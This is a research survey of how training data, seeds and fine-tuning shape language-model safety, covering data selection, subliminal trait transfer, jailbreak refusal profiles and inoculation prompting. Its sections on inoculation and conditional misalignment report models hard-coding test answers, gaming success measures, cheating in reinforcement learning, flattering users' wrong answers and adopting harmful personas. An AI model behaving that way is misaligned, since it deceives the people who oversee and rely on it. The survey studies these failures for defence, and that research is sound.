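A developer choosing between datasets can train a small model on each one, then train the large model on the dataset that produced the best small model. This requires no theory of learning, but it assumes that datasets rank in the same order for small and large models. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *DataDecide*. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 pretraining datasets, using three random seeds.

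Decision accuracy is the share of dataset pairs for which the winner at the small size also wins at 1 billion parameters. With 25 datasets there are 300 pairs, and guessing would get half right. Comparisons at 150 million parameters got about 80 percent right, which corresponds to a Kendall's τ of about 0.6. Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of model size, and a 150-million-parameter model takes about 2 percent as much compute to train as the target. Eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several model sizes gave no better decisions for the same compute.

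Prediction accuracy depended on the test used to compare the datasets. On ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, small models predicted the better dataset well with about 100,000 times less compute than the target models. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only models that did better than chance were partly trained copies of the target models. Small models' scores became more useful when Magnusson and colleagues recorded the probability of the correct answer instead of whether the model chose it. This raised decision accuracy on two coding tests from near chance to about 80 percent, although the small models could barely solve the problems.

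High decision accuracy doesn't guarantee a good choice. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) considers a ranking that puts the worst of the 25 datasets first and the others in the right order. That ranking gets 24 of the 300 pairs wrong, so its decision accuracy is 92 percent, which is higher than any small model achieved. A developer who followed it would pick the worst dataset and lose 7.6 percentage points of benchmark accuracy.

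### When the rankings reverse

Some differences between the dataset rankings from small and large models are noise. At 1 billion parameters, a dataset's score could vary across random seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 points on most tests. But rankings can also reverse because a dataset's advantage depends on how the model trains.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that a slight increase in the learning rate changed which of two web datasets was better for a 125-million-parameter model. They explain this with an approximation for a single training step. If g is the gradient on the training data, v the gradient on the validation data, H the curvature of the validation loss and η the learning rate, the step changes the validation loss by about

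−η(v·g) + ½η²(gᵀHg).

Suppose v·g is 1 for dataset A and 0.8 for dataset B, and gᵀHg is 8 for A and 2 for B. At a learning rate of 0.01, A reduces the loss by 0.0096 and B by 0.0079. At 0.1, A reduces it by 0.06 and B by 0.07. A points more directly toward the goal, but large steps overshoot more on A.

Developers of large models usually tune the learning rate for the dataset they have chosen, so Wang and colleagues wanted small models to predict which dataset would be best after tuning. Across 23 datasets, rankings from three kinds of small model correlated below 0.75 with the tuned large model's ranking at standard learning rates, and above 0.92 at learning rates below 0.0001. They also proved that very small learning rates preserve the ranking in a simplified model that is wide enough and trains only its last layer. They criticise *DataDecide* for using the same settings for every dataset,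 since its rankings may be specific to those settings. Their own target models had at most 1 billion parameters and saw each example only once.

Model size matters more when training data is repeated. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, mixed a fixed set of 100 million tokens with general web text and varied the number of passes through that set. On a collection of mathematical and scientific text, 16 passes worked better than 8 for a model with 50 million parameters. At 520 million parameters, 8 passes worked better in all 12 comparisons and needed half the training. More training lowers the loss, but repetition raises the loss on new text, and this harm seems to grow faster with model size.

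Using results from several small model sizes reduced the risk of a bad choice. For each of two other datasets, Wang and Kanamori used the trend across three sizes to shortlist three numbers of passes. At 520 million parameters, both shortlists contained the best of the seven numbers tested. A developer using this method still has to train the large model three times, but does not need to know why the ranking changes.

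### Calculating data from the wanted structure

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, start from an internal structure they want a network to have and calculate which changes to the data should produce it. If μ measures the structure and h is the extra weight that training gives to one kind of example, the susceptibility is

χ = dμ/dh, evaluated at h = 0.

A susceptibility is the first-order response of a structure to a small change in the training data. With several structures and several kinds of example, the susceptibilities form a table χ, and a set of small data changes dh produces the structural changes dμ = χ·dh.

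The method can estimate this table without retraining. It samples many slightly altered versions of the trained weights, favouring those with low loss. It then computes the covariance between a structure's measure and the loss on an example, which shows whether the two rise and fall together across these versions. Giving an example more weight makes versions that do badly on it less likely, so the covariance shows how the measure's average would shift.

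To choose data, the designer inverts the table. Suppose one unit of example type A raises structure 1 by 2 and structure 2 by 1, while one unit of type B raises both by 1. The designer wants to raise structure 1 by 0.1 without changing structure 2. This requires

2a + b = 0.1 and a + b = 0,

so a = 0.1 and b = −0.1. The designer adds a little of type A and removes as much of type B. If there are more types of example than structures, many changes would work, and the method picks the smallest. If no type of example affects a structure, no change to the data can produce it.

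Wang and Murfet tested this by targeting the induction circuit in a language model with 3 million parameters. This circuit is a group of attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by copying what came after it earlier. They used susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely linked to the circuit, then trained four models at each of four weights for these tokens. With a weight of 0, the circuit almost never formed. With weights of 2 and 4, it formed earlier and was stronger than with the normal weight of 1. But every change from the normal weight raised the model's loss on ordinary text. The reweighted tokens were mostly repetitions, so a designer who understood the circuit could probably have guessed which ones to choose.

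In two simpler checks on the same kind of model, the researchers chose the changes to the training data by hand. Removing long runs of spaces broke up an internal pattern that organized spaces by how many came before them. Adding long runs of closing curly brackets created a similar pattern for brackets.

The harder test used the bracket task of Li and colleagues, in which small transformers, with at most about 150,000 weights, can learn either to count brackets or to check their nesting. Wang and Murfet tried to control which rule the models learned by changing the complexity of each solution, which they measured with the local learning coefficient, λ. Halving the tolerated extra loss shrinks the region of acceptable weights around a solution by a factor of about 2^λ, so a low λ means many nearby weights work almost as well.

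Bayesian theory predicts that if two solutions fit n examples equally well, the one with the lower λ is more probable by a factor of roughly n raised to the difference in λ. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 0.5, this factor is about 100. The method assumes that gradient descent also tends to find solutions with lower λ, but this is still a hypothesis.

The researchers used the susceptibilities to identify strings that should make one rule more complex relative to the other. Strings such as (()))), which nest correctly except for two extra closing brackets at the end, should make the nesting rule more complex. Strings whose numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by two, often with closing brackets first, should make the counting rule more complex. The researchers added many strings of one type or the other and trained 100 models on each dataset. A model's score is the share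 of strings with equal counts but the wrong order that it rejects, as the nesting rule requires.

| Training data | Wanted rule | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 31.0% |
| More nearly nested strings | Counting | 0.4% |
| More nearly equal strings | Nesting | 49.7% |

Both changes worked in the intended direction, although none of the added strings distinguished the two rules. But the second change worked by making both solutions simpler, nesting much more than counting, and not by making counting more complex as expected. The calculation applies to very small changes, and these were large. A designer who trusted its explanation would have been right about the result but wrong about the learner.

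The designer also needed models that had already learned each rule, and found them by testing models on the disputed strings. In this task, the designer could have taught nesting more easily by adding some of those strings, correctly labeled, to the training data. Patterning would be more useful if the designer could recognize an unwanted structure inside a model without knowing which inputs would reveal it.

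The computation required is a major obstacle to using the method on large models. Measuring enough susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall as models grow, because the computation for efficient training increases with the square of model size, while the computation for measuring a checkpoint increases only in proportion to size. They also suggest training another model to predict susceptibilities. Even if measurements took little computation, a designer would have to know which internal structures produce safe behaviour, and researchers cannot yet specify those for large models.

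### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A curator who judges data by reading it assumes that an example teaches a model roughly what it would teach a person. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is an exception to this assumption. In their main experiment, a model instructed to love owls writes sequences of numbers, and a filter removes any other text. A student model fine-tuned on the numbers then also prefers owls. The researchers call the first model the teacher, although it does not choose examples to teach anything.

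Cloud and colleagues found that the trait mostly passed only between models that shared a base model, and gave a theoretical reason. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Its outputs on any input change by about JΔ, where J lists how much each output depends on each weight. If the student learns to copy these outputs by reducing the squared error, its first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

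Δ·(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. If Δ was itself a gradient step toward liking owls, copying the teacher on any input will therefore tend to move the student toward liking owls, or at least not away from it. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the overlap can have either sign.

Suppose a teacher model and its students each have two weights, u and w. A model's preference for owls is w, and its output on number sequences is u·w. The teacher starts at u = 1 and w = 0, and training raises w to 0.2, so its number output also rises to 0.2. A student that starts from the same weights learns to copy this output by raising w to about 0.2, and so acquires the preference. A student that starts at u = −1 and w = 0 initially gives the same outputs, but it learns to copy the teacher by lowering w to about −0.2, so it ends up disliking owls.

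Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, found a similar mechanism in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. A student trained only on the teacher's outputs for random noise could learn to recognise digits if it shared the teacher's starting weights. The shared output layer played much the same role as u. Freezing the student's input layer prevented the transfer, but freezing its output layer did not impair it.

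Later experiments show that a shared starting point helps but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used numbers to pass animal preferences between small open models. For each teacher-student pair, they counted the runs in which the student's preference was stronger than that of every control student trained on neutral numbers.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs (points) |
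|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different data | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different starting weights, same data | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
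| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Using the same model had by far the strongest effect. Sharing only the starting weights helped in Pythia, but in OLMo it had no more effect than sharing nothing. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a similar difference with larger models. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, another copy of Qwen named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, while a Llama model trained on the same sequences did so in a few percent. That experiment used one seed per setting.

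One explanation for these differences is that the student copies a direction in the teacher's internal activity. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) measured the direction that an instruction to love an animal produced in the original model. The effect of adding this direction to the model's activity predicted which of 16 animal preferences a student would learn, with a correlation of 0.75. The directions also helped a model predict numbers written by a copy of itself with the same preference, but they did not reliably help with another model's numbers.

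Whether a preference passes to the student also depends on how the student is fine-tuned. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that a preference for cats passed best with small LoRA matrices and one for eagles with larger ones. Neither passed when they trained all the weights. They also trained a Qwen model on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using a prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. The student named wolves as its favourite animal in up to 98 percent of its answers with that prompt, but in only about 1 percent with Qwen's usual prompt. Transfer doesn't always depend on LoRA, because Tang and colleagues saw it in a small Pythia model when they trained every weight. They also saw it with plain gradient descent, which Blank and colleagues had thought could not produce it.

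The numbers contain some information about the trait. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, 40 to 92 percent of the transfer remained in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 percent remained in OLMo. A person could measure those frequencies but would have no reason to connect them with an animal. To judge the risk, a curator needs to know which model wrote the data and how closely that model is related to the one that will train on it.

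### Good examples that make a model worse

Training data can also have harmful effects when every example is appropriate and its meaning is clear. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on behaviour that was right in one setting, then tested them in settings where it would be wrong. They trained some models to recommend keeping and sharing research data, then asked them about the private data of an app's users. They trained others to select farm animals by sex, then asked them about hiring people. They trained the last group on descriptions of dangerous acts, such as animals leaping from cliffs, then asked about human safety.

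Each training set had 1,000 examples, and another language model checked that the answers were appropriate. The table shows how often four models gave misaligned answers in the matching test before and after training.

| Model | Gender equality | Privacy | Physical safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6% to 34.4% | 1.0% to 11.9% | 6.9% to 18.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6% to 29.2% | 0.2% to 15.3% | 6.3% to 17.0% |
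| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0% to 43.6% | 2.4% to 31.2% | 25.8% to 31.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.4% to 51.1% | 2.2% to 28.2% | 20.9% to 27.2% |

Unlike emergent misalignment, the effect stayed mostly within the matching subject. No model gave misaligned answers more than 2 percent of the time on a standard test for emergent misalignment, so a developer who relied on such a test would have missed the problem.

Bakman and colleagues wrote the test questions to resemble the training questions, so these rates are weak evidence of how common the problem is in practice. But rewording the privacy questions only reduced the effect and did not remove it. They also found 391 ordinary examples in Dolly, a public instruction dataset, that involve choosing between options, such as which vehicles to avoid to prevent a flat tyre. Training on these produced more unfair answers about groups of people than training on 391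 random Dolly examples.

Part of the cause seems to be how the original model represents the questions. Before fine-tuning, its internal activity was almost as similar between training and test questions as between two training questions. Fine-tuning then shifted its activity on both kinds of question in similar directions. Training the model to represent the two kinds less similarly reduced misalignment substantially in most cases. The models still learned most of the training task, though not quite as well as with ordinary fine-tuning.

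Adding 50 examples of handling private data well also brought the privacy problem back to its original level, while adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably reduce it. A curator can add those 50 examples without measuring the model's internal activity, but needs to know that training on research data could affect answers about privacy.

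## Which safety methods and findings carry over to other models

Researchers usually test a safety method on a few models, and developers then want to use the results on others. They may carry over any of three things:

- A recipe is a procedure, such as early stopping, that the developer runs again on the new model.
- A fitted component is a set of numbers calculated from one model, such as a direction in its internal activity.
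- A measurement is something researchers observed in one model, such as how often it refuses harmful requests.

A method can work on a new model even if the specific values found on the old one don't carry over. For example, early stopping worked on several models trained on insecure code, but the last safe training step varied between runs.

### Refusal in 150 models

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would fail to refuse the same harmful prompts if it were pretrained again on the same data and given the same safety training. They took the 75 DataDecide models with 1 billion parameters (25 pretraining datasets with three seeds each) and gave each model the same safety post-training with two seeds, which made 150 models.

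Each model answered 3,212 prompts 20 times each, and every prompt disguised a harmful request. A model's refusal profile lists the share of answers to each prompt that did not refuse. With only 20 answers per prompt, chance would keep even two identical models' profiles from correlating perfectly. Chang and colleagues therefore divided the correlation between two profiles by √(ρ₁·ρ₂), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the profiles' reliabilities. They estimated each reliability from how well separate halves of that model's answers agree. If the raw correlation is 0.76 and both reliabilities are 0.95, the corrected correlation is 0.80.

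| What the two models share | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run, with different post-training seeds | 0.984 |
| Data and pretraining seed, but separate pretraining runs | 0.844 |
| Data only | 0.811 |
| Neither data nor pretraining run | 0.779 |

Changing the pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 data recipes.

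The figure of 0.844 comes from one data recipe, for which models with different pretraining seeds correlated at 0.814. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of that recipe's models twice more from identical starting weights, with the data in the same order. This did little to restore the match, because a seed doesn't fix everything about a run. Graphics processors can add numbers in a varying order, and rounding makes (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 differ slightly from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Such differences can grow over a long run. Even with the same hardware and software, the two reruns correlated at only 0.851.

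The data recipe explained 49 percent of the variance in how often a model failed to refuse overall, the pretraining run 32 percent and the post-training seed 19 percent. The estimate for the data recipe is rough, with a 95 percent interval from 12 to 70 percent.

Much of a model's pattern of refusals carries over to other models. When a model failed to refuse a prompt at least 90 percent of the time, a second model from the same pretraining run did the same in 75 percent of cases. The figure was 61 percent for a model from another run on the same data and 59 percent for a model trained on different data. A list of prompts that one model failed to refuse is therefore a good place to start testing a new model, but it will miss some of the new model's failures and include some prompts that are no longer a problem.

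All 150 models come from one family and have 1 billion parameters. The gap between pretraining runs was slightly larger at 150 and 300 million parameters, but three small sizes can't show what happens in much larger models. The automatic judge also missed many refusals, and a check against human labels lowered the average non-refusal rate from 53 to 28 percent. Human labels for four of the models still showed a gap between pretraining runs.

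### Harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two harmless instruction datasets, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They then measured how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. The share rose substantially in every combination, but the size of the increase varied.

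In the most extreme case, Llama's score after four passes through one dataset ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. Some of this variation comes from randomness in the models' answers. But with 440 requests, that randomness gives each score a standard deviation of at most 2 percentage points, so differences between the trained models probably contributed too.

The damage also depended on how new the data were to the model. When Fraser and colleagues trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, it became much less harmful than when they trained it on the original answers. They tested this only with Llama, but if it holds more widely, a dataset that one model could safely train on might do more harm to another that would have answered differently.

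### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting requires few assumptions about a model's internals. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves it out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in separate papers, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*. In one test, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals.

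Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising to the model, so training changes its general behavior less. Suppose training raises the probability p of a harmful answer by reducing the loss −log p. The gradient on the model's score for that answer is proportional to 1 − p. If p is 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it, the instruction cuts 1 − p from 0.99 to 0.1 at the start of training. If the model ignores the instruction, p stays at 0.01 and the gradient is not reduced.

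On this account, the same instruction can work on one model and fail on another. Tan and colleagues tested this by teaching Qwen2.5-7B that a character called Alice answers in capitals and one called Bob in Spanish. Inoculation prompts that relied on these associations worked after the model had learned them, but not before.

A developer can check a prompt in advance by measuring how strongly it brings out the behaviour in the starting model. Wichers and colleagues compared this measure with how well each prompt worked and found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. The check failed in a fifth case, a Qwen base model that had not learned to follow instructions. None of the prompts brought out the behaviour in that model before training, yet some still inoculated against it, so the explanation above is incomplete. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also reports that prompts asking for misaligned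 behaviour often failed to produce it, perhaps because safety training led the starting model to refuse.

A prompt's wording can matter a great deal. To stop Gemma-2B from learning to agree with users' wrong answers, Wichers and colleagues told it to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct. Changing "behave" to "respond" made the prompt much less effective.

### Results on different models

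Inoculation prompting has worked on several models. Tan and colleagues replicated their emergent misalignment results on GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-32B. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tested three base models of the same size, two of which had gone through alignment pretraining. The three models gave misaligned answers 6.6 to 7.3 percent of the time without inoculation and 0.2 to 0.3 percent of the time with it.

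Results for other behaviours were less consistent. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned three models of about 30 billion parameters on data showing bad behaviour. The table gives how strongly each model showed the behaviour without being asked, after ordinary fine-tuning and after a version of inoculation that also mixes in clean examples, averaged over three seeds. The first and third rows are percentages, and the other two are scores out of 100.

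| Unwanted behaviour | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-4-31B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding answers to coding tests | 96.3 to 4.9 | 98.5 to 5.3 | 87.1 to 5.7 |
| Gaming a stated measure of success | 78.4 to 16.9 | 80.7 to 17.7 | 44.2 to 31.3 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 29.8 to 17.7 | Not learned | 14.9 to 14.7 |
| Harassment in replies | 24.7 to 18.2 | 22.8 to 19.5 | 8.8 to 20.3 |

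Inoculation nearly eliminated hard-coding in every model. It reduced harassment slightly in Qwen and Gemma but more than doubled it in OLMo. Training on this data never taught Gemma to agree with wrong answers, so inoculation had nothing to prevent. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* finds that even where inoculation reduces agreement with wrong answers, it rarely leads a model to correct the user.

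Studies of inoculation in reinforcement learning report conflicting results. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that inoculation almost eliminated cheating on a number puzzle in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. In *Steering RL Training*, inoculation gave Qwen3-4B only modest protection against cheating on coding problems, and its effect varied widely between runs. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) also found that it only partly suppressed cheating on coding tasks, and the model lost most of the accuracy it would have gained from training. The studies used different tasks and prompts, so the choice of model may not explain the disagreement.

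The type of training may determine how specific the instruction has to be. Mallen, who worked with Wichers, notes that general instructions worked in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while fine-tuning on fixed examples needed instructions that closely described the misbehaviour. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training some of its Claude models.

### Behaviour that returns under other prompts

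Inoculated models can still misbehave when a prompt resembles their training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The model later gave misaligned answers when the prompt described it as truth-seeking or honest. Neither the original model nor one trained on secure code did this.

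How much of the unwanted behaviour returns depends on the model. Dubiński and colleagues tested models trained on insecure code presented as course material, a framing that had seemed to prevent emergent misalignment. When they phrased the test questions like the course requests, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time and GPT-4o only 0.3 percent. They also trained models on answers the models had written themselves, which should fit the instruction better. This greatly reduced the problem in DeepSeek-V3.1 but not in Qwen3-32B.

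The random seed also matters. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against taking on the identity of Adolf Hitler, using an instruction about adopting unexpected characters when roleplaying. When they then gave the trained models the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some never called themselves Hitler, while others did so up to 90 percent of the time.

A developer can't easily guess which prompts will bring the behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that, in Qwen2.5 models, the best predictor was how similar the trained model's internal activity on a prompt was to its activity on the inoculated training prompts. This predicted better than similarity in wording or meaning. The developer therefore has to repeat the measurement on each trained model.

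Part of the benefit of inoculation prompting may not come from inoculation. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* shows that, in several of seven setups, training with a fixed but irrelevant prompt can also make a behaviour rarer once the prompt is removed. The model partly learns to show the trained behaviour only when it sees that prompt, and this can suppress wanted behaviour too. Each result comes from a single seed.

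Clean examples help with both problems. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) tested six combinations of model and behaviour, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and three seeds each. Only 5 percent of the distinct examples were free of the unwanted behaviour. The researchers repeated these until they made up a quarter of the training data, and paired them with varied ordinary prompts instead of the inoculation prompt. The unwanted behaviour became rarer than with plain inoculation in all six combinations, and on average the models kept more of the wanted behaviour. The clean examples show the model how to behave without the inoculation prompt, so its behaviour there depends less on its inductive bias.

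Even then, a user can bring the behaviour back by typing the inoculation prompt. Africa and Holmes replaced the prompt with a new token that users can't type. They trained the token before fine-tuning the model and removed it afterwards. In Qwen, replacing the prompt cut misaligned answers on a sports-advice task from 32 to 0.1 percent when a user typed the English instruction. In OLMo, however, the token also weakened the wanted behaviour. The method ran on all three models, but each needed its own token because a token is a list of numbers that works in only one model.

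### Directions fitted to one model

Steering directions, which researchers add to a model's activity or block to change its behaviour, are also specific to one model. Researchers can find a direction by averaging the model's activity on text that shows a behaviour and subtracting the average on text that doesn't.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses such directions during training. The developer first finds a direction v, scaled to length 1, that represents an unwanted concept. Throughout fine-tuning, the model's activity h is replaced at chosen layers by

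h′ = h − (h·v)v.

If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4). Training can't reduce the loss by using the first number at that layer, so the solution has to rely on something else. The developer stops removing the direction once fine-tuning ends. Nadaf's experiment similarly blocked directions linked to recklessness during a harmful fine-tune.

A developer can't simply copy v into another model. If the first model represents each token with 4,096 numbers and the second uses 5,120, v has too few entries. Even two models with the same architecture can arrange their numbers differently. Suppose model B is a copy of model A with its two internal numbers swapped, and the next layer's weights swapped to match. The models give identical outputs, but a concept at (1, 0) in A is at (0, 1) in B. Removing A's direction from B would delete whatever B represents at (1, 0) and leave the concept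 untouched.

Nothing makes separate pretraining runs arrange a model's internal directions in the same way. Two unrelated directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so removing one would leave over 99.9 percent of the other. Models fine-tuned from the same base model start with the same arrangement, so a direction has a better chance of carrying over between them. Even then, a direction found with one dataset may not match the direction found with another. In an Olmo model, the medical advice and insecure code datasets gave almost unrelated directions.

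Classifiers that read a model's internal activity also have to be rebuilt for each model. In *Steering RL Training*, researchers trained one on Qwen3-4B to recognise responses that cheated on coding problems, then penalised the responses it flagged. Cheating fell from about 79 percent to zero, although the classifier was right only 80 percent of the time during training. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports that a related method reduced cheating in both Phi-4-mini and Qwen3 models, which suggests that the procedure for building such tools can carry over between model families.

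### Translating directions between models

A developer can sometimes translate a direction instead of finding it again. One way is to run both models on the same texts and record their activity, aᵢ in the first model and bᵢ in the second. The developer then looks for the matrix M that minimises

Σ‖M·aᵢ − bᵢ‖²,

and uses M·v as the direction in the second model. In the example with swapped numbers, M swaps them back and turns (1, 0) into (0, 1). M needs at least as many texts as the first model has internal numbers, because with fewer, many different matrices fit the data equally well.

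Chang and colleagues cite two successful attempts to translate refusal from one model to another. In 2025, Oozeer and colleagues used a map to carry it between two sizes of model, and in 2026, Bosco and Srinivasan used a rotation to carry it into other architectures. These results fit the earlier finding that values resemble one another in similar patterns across different models. Models may relate concepts to each other in much the same way but store them in different places.

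Translating a direction still requires access to both models, and the map M must be fitted separately for each pair. The developer doesn't need to collect new examples of the behaviour, but still has to run the new model and test whether the translated direction works.

### Patterns that hold across model families

Some effects of post-training recur across model families. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) asked models for random choices, such as a digit or a roll of a die. They compared checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 on 15 tasks, using 100 different openings for the answer. Before post-training, answer probabilities varied widely with the opening. After supervised fine-tuning, nearly all openings gave the same probabilities, which closely matched those from one opening in the base model. Later training mostly concentrated probability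 on answers that were already common.

Samanta and colleagues also found that one family's base model contained a pattern close to what the other family showed after fine-tuning. They call this a prediction, but they chose the best match from 100 candidates by comparing them with the fine-tuned model, which a developer couldn't have done before training. The two families are also less independent than they seem, because OLMo 2's post-training builds on Tülu 3's.

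A wider comparison suggests that such effects vary widely in size. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each of a set of factual questions and counted how often all ten were essentially the same. This happened for 28.5 percent of questions with the post-trained Qwen3-14B and 1 percent with its base model. The figure was 5.5 percent for a Llama model, 1 percent for a Mistral model and 0.5 percent for Tülu 3.

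Liu traces most of the narrowing to training on preferences, while Samanta and colleagues trace it to the earlier supervised stage. The two findings may not conflict, since choosing a random number is very different from answering a factual question. But a developer who wanted to preserve variety in a new model wouldn't know from these studies which stage to change.

### Testing a new model

Measuring how a dataset affects safety takes several pretraining runs. When Chang and colleagues compared two data recipes using one model from each, the ranking disagreed with the recipes' six-model averages 23 percent of the time. One model's overall rate of non-refusal typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.4 percentage points, about as much as the recipes differed from each other. Averaging three pretraining runs reduced the error to 2 points. Because the error shrinks with the square root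 of the number of runs, reducing it to 1 point would take about 12 runs.

Repeating only the post-training is cheaper but misses the variation between pretraining runs. But few developers can afford to repeat pretraining for large models. Chang and colleagues cite a study in which each run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours of GPU time. A developer with only one run can still measure that model accurately, but can't tell how much of the result is due to the data.

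After a new pretraining run, the developer should repeat the safety tests, even if the data and seed are the same. The developer also needs to refit steering directions and classifiers or translate them to the new model. Training methods need retesting too, with several seeds where possible, because the same version of inoculation prompting reduced harassment in two models and increased it in a third.

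Developers have particular reason to be cautious about results from small models. Wichers and colleagues reduced agreement with wrong answers in Gemma-2B, but a similar recipe made almost no difference in OLMo-3.1-32B. Size may not be the reason, since the models also came from different families and the recipes weren't identical. Before training a larger model, a developer can at least check the method's assumptions on it, for example by measuring whether the inoculation prompt brings out the unwanted behaviour.

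## When trial and error can replace knowledge of the learner

A developer who retests every new model and retrains those that fail can manage with little understanding of how models learn. Some researchers think that safe AI requires a science of how training data shape a network's internal structure, while others expect good data and repeated attempts to be enough, as they have been for most of machine learning. A few are looking for training methods that would be safe no matter what the model learned.

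### The argument for a science of generalization

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) argues that alignment requires a science of how models learn. According to the paper, equally accurate networks can generalize differently because their internal computations differ. Most current alignment methods, including fine-tuning on good examples and training on human preferences, work by changing the data a model learns from. Developers therefore control the network's internal structure only indirectly, through a process they can't yet predict.

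Even a training signal that perfectly describes the wanted behaviour may not be enough. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the Bayesian theory behind Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment to compare a simple solution with a more complex one that fits the data better. After n examples, the log-odds in favour of the simple solution are roughly

Δλ·log n − Δℓ·n,

where Δλ is the extra complexity of the accurate solution and Δℓ is the extra loss of the simple one on each example. Suppose the accurate solution follows all of a designer's rules and the simple one ignores some rare exceptions. If Δλ is 10 and Δℓ is 0.01, the simple solution stays more probable until the learner has seen about 9,100 examples. If the exceptions are a tenth as common, so that Δℓ is 0.001, it stays more probable until about 117,000. More data eventually produces what the designer asked for, but the designer can't calculate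 how much is enough without estimating the complexity of both solutions.

Gradient descent may not follow this formula, though Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which transformers moved toward a simpler solution first and a more complex one later. In that experiment the simpler solution generalized while the complex one memorized the training tasks, so a preference for simplicity can help or hurt.

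Tan's *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization* proposes a similar but more empirical research agenda. The aim is to find out which of several solutions with similar loss a language model tends to learn. Tan calls these tendencies generalization propensities. A researcher can measure one by training a model on a narrow signal and testing it for some broader trait, as in the experiments on emergent misalignment. The researcher can then change the training, for example by filtering the pretraining data, and see whether the result changes. Tan tries to avoid the term "inductive bias", which usually refers to much simpler properties than whether a model will deceive people. A designer could learn from such measurements what usually happens without knowing why, so they require less theory than Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues have in mind.

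Machine learning has advanced with almost no theory of this kind, an obvious objection that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer with the history of the steam engine. Hoogland (2025) tells that history in more detail in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. Engineers improved the engines by tinkering until higher pressures led to accidents, including a boiler explosion in Norwich in 1817 that killed ten people. A parliamentary committee then recommended safety valves, pressure tests, and wrought iron instead of cast iron, and a theory of heat followed decades later.

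The example also supports trial and error, because the committee made its recommendations before anyone had that theory. It could do so because an exploding boiler is an obvious failure, and engineers could test the next boiler before using it.

Another objection is that nobody may ever understand large networks well enough. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that researchers have already found interpretable structure inside large language models, but they concede that researchers may never reach the level of understanding needed for safety.

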